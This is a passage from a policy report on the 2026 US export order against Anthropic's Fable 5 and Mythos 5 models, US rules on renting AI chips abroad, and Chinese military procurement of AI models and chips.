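| 12 June | Licence required; offline for everyone | Licence required; offline for everyone |
| 26 June | No change | No licence required if the bank is on the list; otherwise no change |
| 30 June | No licence required; back online on 1 July | No licence required, but Anthropic still decides whether the bank has access |

On 12 June the Canadian's American colleagues also lost access to the models, although the order did not apply to them. The bank might also have found Fable 5 in internal tools it had forgotten about. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) warned companies to look for tools that automatically send requests to the newest model, because a foreign employee could be using Fable 5 through one of them without knowing.

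From 26 June, access depended on whether an organisation was on the list. At a listed bank, the Canadian in New York could use Mythos 5 again without a licence. Access for the Canadian in Toronto could depend on whether the bank itself or a separate Canadian subsidiary employed them, because the exemption covered listed organisations and "their foreign national employees". Nobody at an unlisted bank had access to either model.

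After 30 June the law no longer prevented Anthropic from restoring Mythos 5 to all its former users, but the company did not do so at once. It restored access for a set of American organisations and wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on access for other domestic and international partners. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use the model after the legal requirement had ended.

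A second order might affect the bank differently. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, the company could cut off the Canadian and leave the American colleagues connected. A future order would then be less disruptive at home and perhaps easier for a government to issue.

### What Anthropic agreed to

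In his second letter, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and said it had promised to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases". Axios noted that he did not elaborate. Most of what is known about the terms comes from Anthropic's 30 June post.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. The company made four broader commitments as well:

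- For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to help with testing.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant ways round its safeguards, and send them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
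- It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to four security commitments. It is unclear which of them Commerce insisted on. Anthropic described them as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals, but a company in its position would want to present concessions as initiatives. The first commitment, to give the government early access to models, matters most because Executive Order 14409 only allows the government to invite developers to do this, and Anthropic made the promise while two of its products needed a licence.

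Anthropic also proposed a common scale for rating how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. The scale has four parts: how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale was needed because the company and the government had spent the first days disagreeing about severity with no agreed way to measure it. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS instead publish the technical features that concern it, listing them in a temporary export category for new technologies, so that every developer could see the threshold.

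### Experts, allies and a customer

Cybersecurity experts mostly opposed the order. Over the first weekend, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led an open letter asking the government to reverse it. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories argued that losing the models hurt defenders more than attackers, and that other leading models had the same weakness as Fable 5. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, including executives from Nvidia and Adobe. Some of the signatories' firms probably used Anthropic's models, but the signatories were also well placed to judge the technical claim.

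The European Commission responded on 14 June. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, agreed that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). He said the episode further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands made similar arguments (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

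The Commission then held talks with the White House about access. Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, only days before the order. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. Nothing indicates that the order was aimed at allies, and Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* (2026) argued against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" for Europe. The order still gave European governments a reason to want alternatives.

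This is a familiar drawback of export controls. William Reinsch, who once ran them at the Commerce Department, wrote in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American rules on satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment had pushed buyers towards other suppliers and encouraged other countries to develop their own. He also warned that loose controls would let the technology leak to China and Russia.

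The only known legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, which sued in Washington on 23 June. It had a contract to use Fable 5 and said the model was "integral" to its product, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and asked the court to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

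Anthropic never sued over the order. HSF Kramer concluded that negotiating may get a company faster and better results than going to court, which seems right for a company losing revenue every day. But because no court tested Commerce's theory, Lutnick or a successor can use it again, and the next company will have no ruling to rely on.

### A security concern or political pressure

Officials said they feared misuse of the models. Several of Anthropic's supporters suspected that the administration was punishing the company again, after the Pentagon excluded it in March.

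There is good evidence that the security concern was genuine. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had little to gain from harming the company. Anthropic had itself withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public because it considered the model too dangerous. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that month, so its concern extended beyond Anthropic.

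The timing also fits. An official told Axios on the first day that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems, and the controls lasted 18 days.

It is harder to show that the concern justified the order. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce everything in the Amazon report. If so, Chinese military intelligence could get at home anything that blocking Fable 5 denied it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this claim, but the experts' letter partly supports it, and no official has published a rebuttal. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

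Kessler told Congress that the government relied on its own evaluation of the risks and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He named NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that does such assessments. Anthropic says that researchers there tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre may have reached this view only after the order. Publishing the centre's evaluation would help most in determining whether Lutnick had good grounds.

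An export control is also a poor match for the stated problem, because it applies only to foreigners, and a flaw in the safeguards is as useful to a criminal in the United States as to a spy abroad. The order better fits an American concern, reported by Semafor, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That would explain why the second letter consisted of a list of approved American institutions, but it would not explain the controls on Fable 5, which anyone could buy.

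The argument that the export order was political pressure rests mainly on circumstantial evidence. The administration had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk that year, on a record that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later called "slim". Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever". But he did not issue the order, and his approval is little evidence of Lutnick's reasons. No document or witness has shown that Commerce acted to punish the company.

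The two sides disagree about what happened just before the first letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved the model before its release, and that officials contacted the company on the Friday of the order. Both accounts could be true, in which case Anthropic had a few hours at most to reconsider a product that officials had cleared days earlier, and its refusal looks less reckless than Sacks suggested.

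Politics may have had more to do with how the dispute ended. Amodei met Trump at the G7 summit in France in mid-June, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat. Anthropic's engineers were also meeting officials almost daily, so it is impossible to tell which talks mattered more. When Lutnick announced the release, he wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much vaguer standard than a working classifier.

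The most plausible explanation is that a real warning prompted the order and bad relations made officials more willing to use their harshest tool. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for Trump and has since criticised him, told his followers on the first day that he could not tell whether the order was legal warfare against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The evidence since then favours hawkishness, but not strongly.

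Whatever its motive, the order gave other developers reason to feel pressured. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked what would make the next company come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.

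## Export rules on AI chips and remote computing

Since 2022, the Commerce Department has controlled exports of the chips used to train and run models like Fable 5. Its order on Fable 5 itself lasted 18 days. In November 2026 it extended the chip controls to data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies. The main purpose of the controls has always been to keep military capability from China. They have probably slowed China's AI companies, but it is much harder to show that they have weakened its armed forces.

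### How a limit on chips could limit a military

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and serving it to many users takes more. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best of these chips. If Chinese developers cannot get enough of them, their models are likely to be weaker or arrive later, and the Chinese military is likely to have worse AI. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a model that plans missile strikes, so the export controls cover China's whole AI industry.

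The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists the uses that worry officials, including weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation.

This reasoning is strongest for abilities that only a new frontier model has, such as finding software flaws that everyone else has missed, and weak for abilities that existing models have. For example, anyone can download V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, and run it on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, about one percent of the computing power at which the new rule starts to apply. Chip controls cannot take away a model that a military already has, but they can delay its next one and limit how widely it uses the current one.

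### Four years of changing controls

In late August 2022, the US Commerce Department sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting their exports. In October it then issued a general rule for China and other highly controlled countries (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later said the aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts".

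Nvidia responded with chips for China that computed as fast as the banned ones but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 Commerce changed its thresholds to cover them. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, Commerce also began to require licences based on where the buyer has its headquarters, even if the chips were going to another country. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary then needed a licence to buy controlled chips, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian owner.

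In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a tiered licensing system for chip exports worldwide. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced closed models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes the intended result as a "trusted technology ecosystem" that foreign adversaries could not enter. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the episode does not show whether worldwide licensing would have worked.

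Companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. In June 2026 Commerce confirmed that firms with Chinese parent companies still needed licences everywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). But Commerce let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that Commerce had not defined the term.

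Trump's policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. That summer he agreed to let sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December he said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent.

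In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) then moved some of these sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An independent laboratory must check each shipment, and the buyer must screen its remote users. The exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The revenue shares are hard to reconcile with the military argument for export controls, because paying Washington does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. A better defence of the sales is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia without giving them its newest chips.

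### What the November rule requires

Commerce released the new rule on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it took effect three days later, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that officials used a power in the 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. Congress had been discussing remote access since at least 2025, so this was hardly a sudden emergency, but advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts and data centres time to stock up.

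The rule creates two licence requirements, one based on a data centre's customers and one based on its location.

The customer requirement applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips knowing they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule covers these data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes the restriction as covering data centres inside the embargoed countries. Officials will review applications case by case.

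Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, according to its technical report. Those chips score about the same as an H200, so renting a cluster of that size would now require a licence. But a developer that rented 750 such chips and used them as efficiently could repeat V3's training run in about five months without passing the threshold. V3 is an old model by late 2026, and the five-month estimate excludes the experiments that preceded the final run. The threshold therefore makes frontier training difficult without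 stopping smaller projects.

Commerce counts several data centres together if they are networked to work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting one cluster between two buildings. It is less clear how the rule applies if a Chinese company rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Training one large model that way would be awkward, but running a finished model or many small experiments would be easy.

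The customer requirement also covers chips that are already abroad, including those inside foreign-made servers. If a data centre bought its chips to serve local customers and later provides significant computing to a Chinese company, whoever makes that change needs a licence.

Commerce has thus restricted remote access without declaring it an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the new rule "materially narrows" Commerce's old advice on cloud computing without entirely reversing it. Commerce controls how the owner may use the chip, which remains subject to American rules after it leaves the United States. This approach has a firmer legal basis than the order on Fable 5 had, because nobody disputes that selling a chip abroad is an export.

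The location requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Officials say these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Commerce can inspect and punish American companies more easily, which is a reasonable ground for the exemption. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, who must wait for a licence.

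Another exemption waives the customer requirement for the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Officials decided that these systems do not pose the same threat. But a customer could use the same chips to train a language model when traffic is low, and Commerce would depend largely on the data centre's operator to detect this.

Commerce may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. The rule formally repeals the diffusion rule, including the export category the Biden administration created for model weights.

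### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer

Suppose a Malaysian company has a data centre in Johor with 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips. It rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer that is training a language model.

Before 19 November, the company did not need an American licence to buy the chips for its own data centre, because it was neither Chinese-owned nor in a restricted country. It did not need one to rent them out either. It might still worry about its past dealings, because Morrison Foerster found that officials used the rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements like this one.

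The 1,000 chips exceed the threshold, with almost 16 million units of processing performance. The company has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". It could instead cut the Chinese customer to 750 chips and rent the rest to someone else. The US government cannot reclaim the hardware remotely, so its main leverage is its control over the next shipment. That would worry an operator much more if it planned to expand.

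| Situation in Johor | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers | No licence | Licence, because of the location |
| An American operator buys chips for local customers | No licence | No licence, but reports on the shipments |
| A Malaysian operator rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | No licence | Licence, because of the customer |
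| An American operator rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | No licence | Licence, because of the customer |
| Either operator rents 500 H200s to a Chinese AI developer | No licence | No licence for the rental |
| Either operator rents 1,000 H200s to a Chinese online shop for recommendations | No licence | No licence for the rental |
| A Chinese-owned operator buys chips | Licence | Licence |

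*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre for Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies.

Malaysia's government chose to cooperate, telling data centres to comply two days after Commerce released the rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The following week it advised them not to serve seven companies on an American blacklist, CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, and the industry needs American chips. Projects that depend on Chinese demand are the most exposed, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) and Mustaffa's *‘Sudden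 chill amid a boom’* (2026).

### Who wrote the rule, and the Megaspeed investigation

The law gives Commerce the power to control exports, but Commerce did not draft this rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

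This was a reversal from July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that the order on Fable 5 needed no review by other agencies. Four months later, other parts of the government were writing the bureau's rules. The wording may also have let Commerce disclaim responsibility for a rule it had not wanted. Either way, the White House and a powerful cabinet secretary set the priority, rather than the agency with the legal power. But Commerce still issues the licences, and because officials review applications case by case, it could make the rule much looser or stricter in practice.

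The rule followed a dispute over Nvidia. In the week before the rule, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed International. The Singapore company provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

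The suspicion remains unproven. The Commerce and Justice Departments said in a joint statement that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American agents inspected the company with the Singapore police. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, but in their statement the departments referred only to conduct that "may have occurred". Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated "potential false declarations" about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

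Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump was right, concern about relations with China delayed a rule that other officials thought national security required. That concern did not prevent the rule, which came out on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

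The affair probably sped up the rule more than it caused it. Wiley called the rule "long-awaited", and the House had already passed a bill on remote access. Megaspeed's case combines two practices that the rule treats differently. The rule directly changes the legal status of renting chips to Chinese companies, which was generally legal before. Smuggling chips into China was already illegal, and the rule addresses it mainly by adding licence checks in five countries.

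### How far behind China is, and how it gets computing power

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimate does not show how much of this gap the chip controls caused, because American companies also have more money and started earlier. The White House accuses Chinese developers of training their models on the answers of American ones. If they did, the gap might otherwise have been wider.

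The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers is a 2024 statement by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, that money had never been the company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. However, DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had sold legally under the 2022 thresholds, so the model is evidence of a badly set limit as much as of its engineers' ingenuity.

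Chip smuggling into China is extensive but hard to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show how well enforcement works, but even the lowest figure would be enough for several clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's V3.

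There seems to be no good public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Johnson mentions reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including the server, that would buy about 300,000 chips, which is hundreds of times the new threshold. Nobody has established how many chips Megaspeed received or who used them. But if the reports are roughly right, renting was at least as important as smuggling, and restricting rentals could matter more than stricter customs checks.

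China's own production is growing, but from a low base. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Nvidia's chips are considerably more powerful, so comparing the two companies by number of chips overstates Huawei's relative capacity.

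Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared total computing power instead. In December 2025 he estimated that Huawei's output was 5 percent of Nvidia's that year and would fall to 2 percent by 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster. McGuire supports the controls, and his forecast depends on Huawei continuing to have trouble making advanced chips. But even if his 2027 figure were five times too low, Huawei would produce only a tenth as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

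Part of Huawei's trouble comes from separate American controls on the machines that make advanced chips. The Commerce Department tightened these controls in the last weeks of the Biden administration, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes. Without these controls, Chinese manufacturers could replace Nvidia's chips much sooner.

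These figures suggest that the controls have limited China's computing power, but they are weak evidence about the effect on its armed forces. A government can give its military priority for scarce chips, so a shortage may mostly affect start-ups and consumers. The military may also need fewer chips if it adapts existing Chinese models instead of training its own. No public measure compares the two countries' military AI, so the claim that chip controls have reduced China's military capability is plausible but unproven.

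### Does a delay help, or does it create a competitor?

Supporters of the controls argue that even a temporary delay is valuable. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". A lead of about seven months, roughly what Anthropic expected to have with Mythos Preview, could be useful if American organisations use it to repair their software, but would be much less useful if nobody acts on it.

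Nvidia has been the most prominent opponent of the controls. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called them a failure and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to about half. By October he put it at zero. The licence requirement for the H20 alone led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025. Huang argued that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will pay Huawei to improve its own and write their software for those instead. They might then stay with Huawei even if Washington lifted the controls.

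The figures show that Nvidia lost sales, but not that the controls alone caused the switch to Chinese chips. China's government had been promoting a domestic chip industry for years before 2022. In September 2025, after Trump had allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips. China seems to want independence from American suppliers whether or not they are willing to sell. Huawei is also limited mainly by how many advanced chips it can get made, which extra demand does little to increase.

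Lost sales also cost Nvidia less while demand exceeds supply, because it can sell many of the same chips elsewhere. This reply would weaken if the AI boom slowed. The concern about software would remain either way and seems to be the opponents' best point, because a generation of engineers trained on Huawei's tools would be hard to win back.

The November rule could give buyers in the five countries it covers more reason to switch to Chinese chips. A Malaysian company that has to wait months for an American licence, for example, has a reason to consider them. For now Huawei can hardly meet demand in China, so it has few chips to export. But if its production grows as planned, slow American licensing would lead more buyers to switch each year.

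There is also a good argument for controlling rented chips less strictly than exported ones. A data centre in Johor can check who its customers are, record how much computing they use and cut off their access, while Commerce has little control over an H200 once it is in China. Yet since January 2026 Commerce has been willing to consider allowing sales of H200s to Chinese buyers, and the new rule applies the same kind of case-by-case review to renting 1,000 of them in Malaysia. If officials approved the sales but refused the rentals, they would be blocking the arrangement that is easier to supervise.

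## The same choices in China, Britain and France

The US government can buy the best models from domestic companies and can stop them from selling abroad. Other governments must either depend on American suppliers or pay for an alternative. China has strong AI developers but too few advanced chips, Britain buys mainly from American companies, and France has hired a French one. These differences affect who sets the military's priorities, where the armed forces use AI first, and what the government keeps under national control.

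### Who supplies China's armed forces

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Xi has urged the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", the use of AI and other new technology in war. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the PLA is supposed to draw on civilian companies and universities and make state-owned arms manufacturers compete with them.

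PLA units publish some of their purchase requests and contract awards. The largest public study of the contract winners is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winners, and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least twice.

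| Type of supplier | Number | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that declare no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The third group won a little under half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed money. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. An earlier CSET study had similarly found that most of the PLA's AI equipment suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. The old arms makers still won the largest contracts, and one of them, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90 contracts.

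Some of these firms are only loosely "civilian". A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. The PLA Rocket Force has flown the company's TB-001 drone around Japan and Taiwan. iFlytek Digital, the most successful company in the group, has close ties to a firm that played a key part in state surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet.

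The PLA's many purchases included a speech translation system, software for combining data, drone simulators, and a model for reorganising swarms of underwater vehicles. Universities with few known military links also won contracts. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker rated low risk, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

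The notices cover only a small part of Chinese military spending. The 2,090 that gave a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, roughly a thousandth of the total. The notices exclude classified purchases, which probably include the most important systems. They may also exaggerate the role of newer firms, because the PLA seems to advertise openly in part to reach suppliers it doesn't already know. McFaul and colleagues therefore show that newer firms can win military work, but not how much of the PLA's AI they supply.

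### What the PLA asked for

A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined requests for bids instead of awards. It drew on more than 9,000 requests from the same two years and concentrated on command, intelligence and targeting. Much of what the PLA wanted resembles Maven.

Many requests targeted American strengths. The PLA wanted to find US ships and submarines, track satellites and interfere with their signals. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others concerned bases at home, including one for more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

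The PLA also has its own reason to want software that advises commanders. Its leaders doubt their officers' judgement and hope that AI will compensate. This is risky, because an officer who cannot be trusted to make a decision may not be able to tell when the software is wrong.

Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, so the requests were probably for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues say the requests do not show which systems worked or entered service. The documents are no longer online, so others cannot easily check the findings. The requests are good evidence of where the PLA looked for help from AI, but they do not reliably show where it used AI first.

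### DeepSeek and other open-weight models

The PLA can run open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers on its own machines without asking the companies. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by the CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, describes requests for such models. A report by two Republican-led House committees, summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), adds more.

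| Date of request | What the PLA wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range using DeepSeek, with "intelligent attack" functions | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek for translation, drafting, and analysis of flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
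| January 2026 | Servers for a command system that could run Qwen and DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | Four Chinese model families, working offline, to write software and build agents | IANS |

The House report also describes a cyber range request dated 10 July, with the same wording as the March 2025 one. The two requests may be for the same project, so counting them separately could count it twice.

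The earliest of these requests was for an office network, and several of the others involve translation, drafting or software. These uses look more like GenAI.mil than autonomous weapons. But the PLA has also asked for DeepSeek to help control groups of unmanned vehicles and to produce propaganda. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used the model.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that call for tools based on DeepSeek. The website that published them posts about 25,000 notices a day, so this is a small number. Private companies won most of the contracts. The clearest case of actual use is in aircraft design, where a senior engineer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said the team was using DeepSeek.

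Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology claim that it uses about 40 percent less energy in training than models like GPT-4, with equal accuracy. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's energy use, so this comparison can only be a rough guess. Sceptics point to unstable response times and small tests, and warn that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Both groups want people to keep control.

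It is less clear whether the companies are helping. According to the Taipei Times (2025), a State Department spokesperson said that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The procurement documents are not enough to confirm this, since a contractor can adapt a published model without the developer's help. The House committees reported that people linked to a PLA cyber unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters. From these visits the committees inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

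The PLA is also not fully independent of American AI. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained their own systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

### Beijing's own limits on chips and models

Beijing also restricts Nvidia's chips, but for a different reason from Washington's. It limits imports of foreign chips so that Chinese companies will buy Chinese ones. In July 2026 it was reportedly preparing to let companies buy some Nvidia H200s. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency.

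The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. Washington had apparently licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong, according to *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026), published by the Russian trade publication CNews. That number is uncertain but consistent with the August restrictions.

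If these reports are right, Beijing chose to bring on part of China's chip shortage in late 2026, accepting slower AI development in the hope of a stronger chip industry later. The drawbacks of that choice grew in November, when Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

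The PLA has not followed the policy consistently. Many of its requests require domestic technology, yet McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed hardware. One was for time on a supercomputer that had to include Nvidia chips. The sixteen H100s in the May 2025 request would fill two servers. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that American export controls should be stricter, though they acknowledge that their evidence shows only that the PLA wants the chips and not how many it has.

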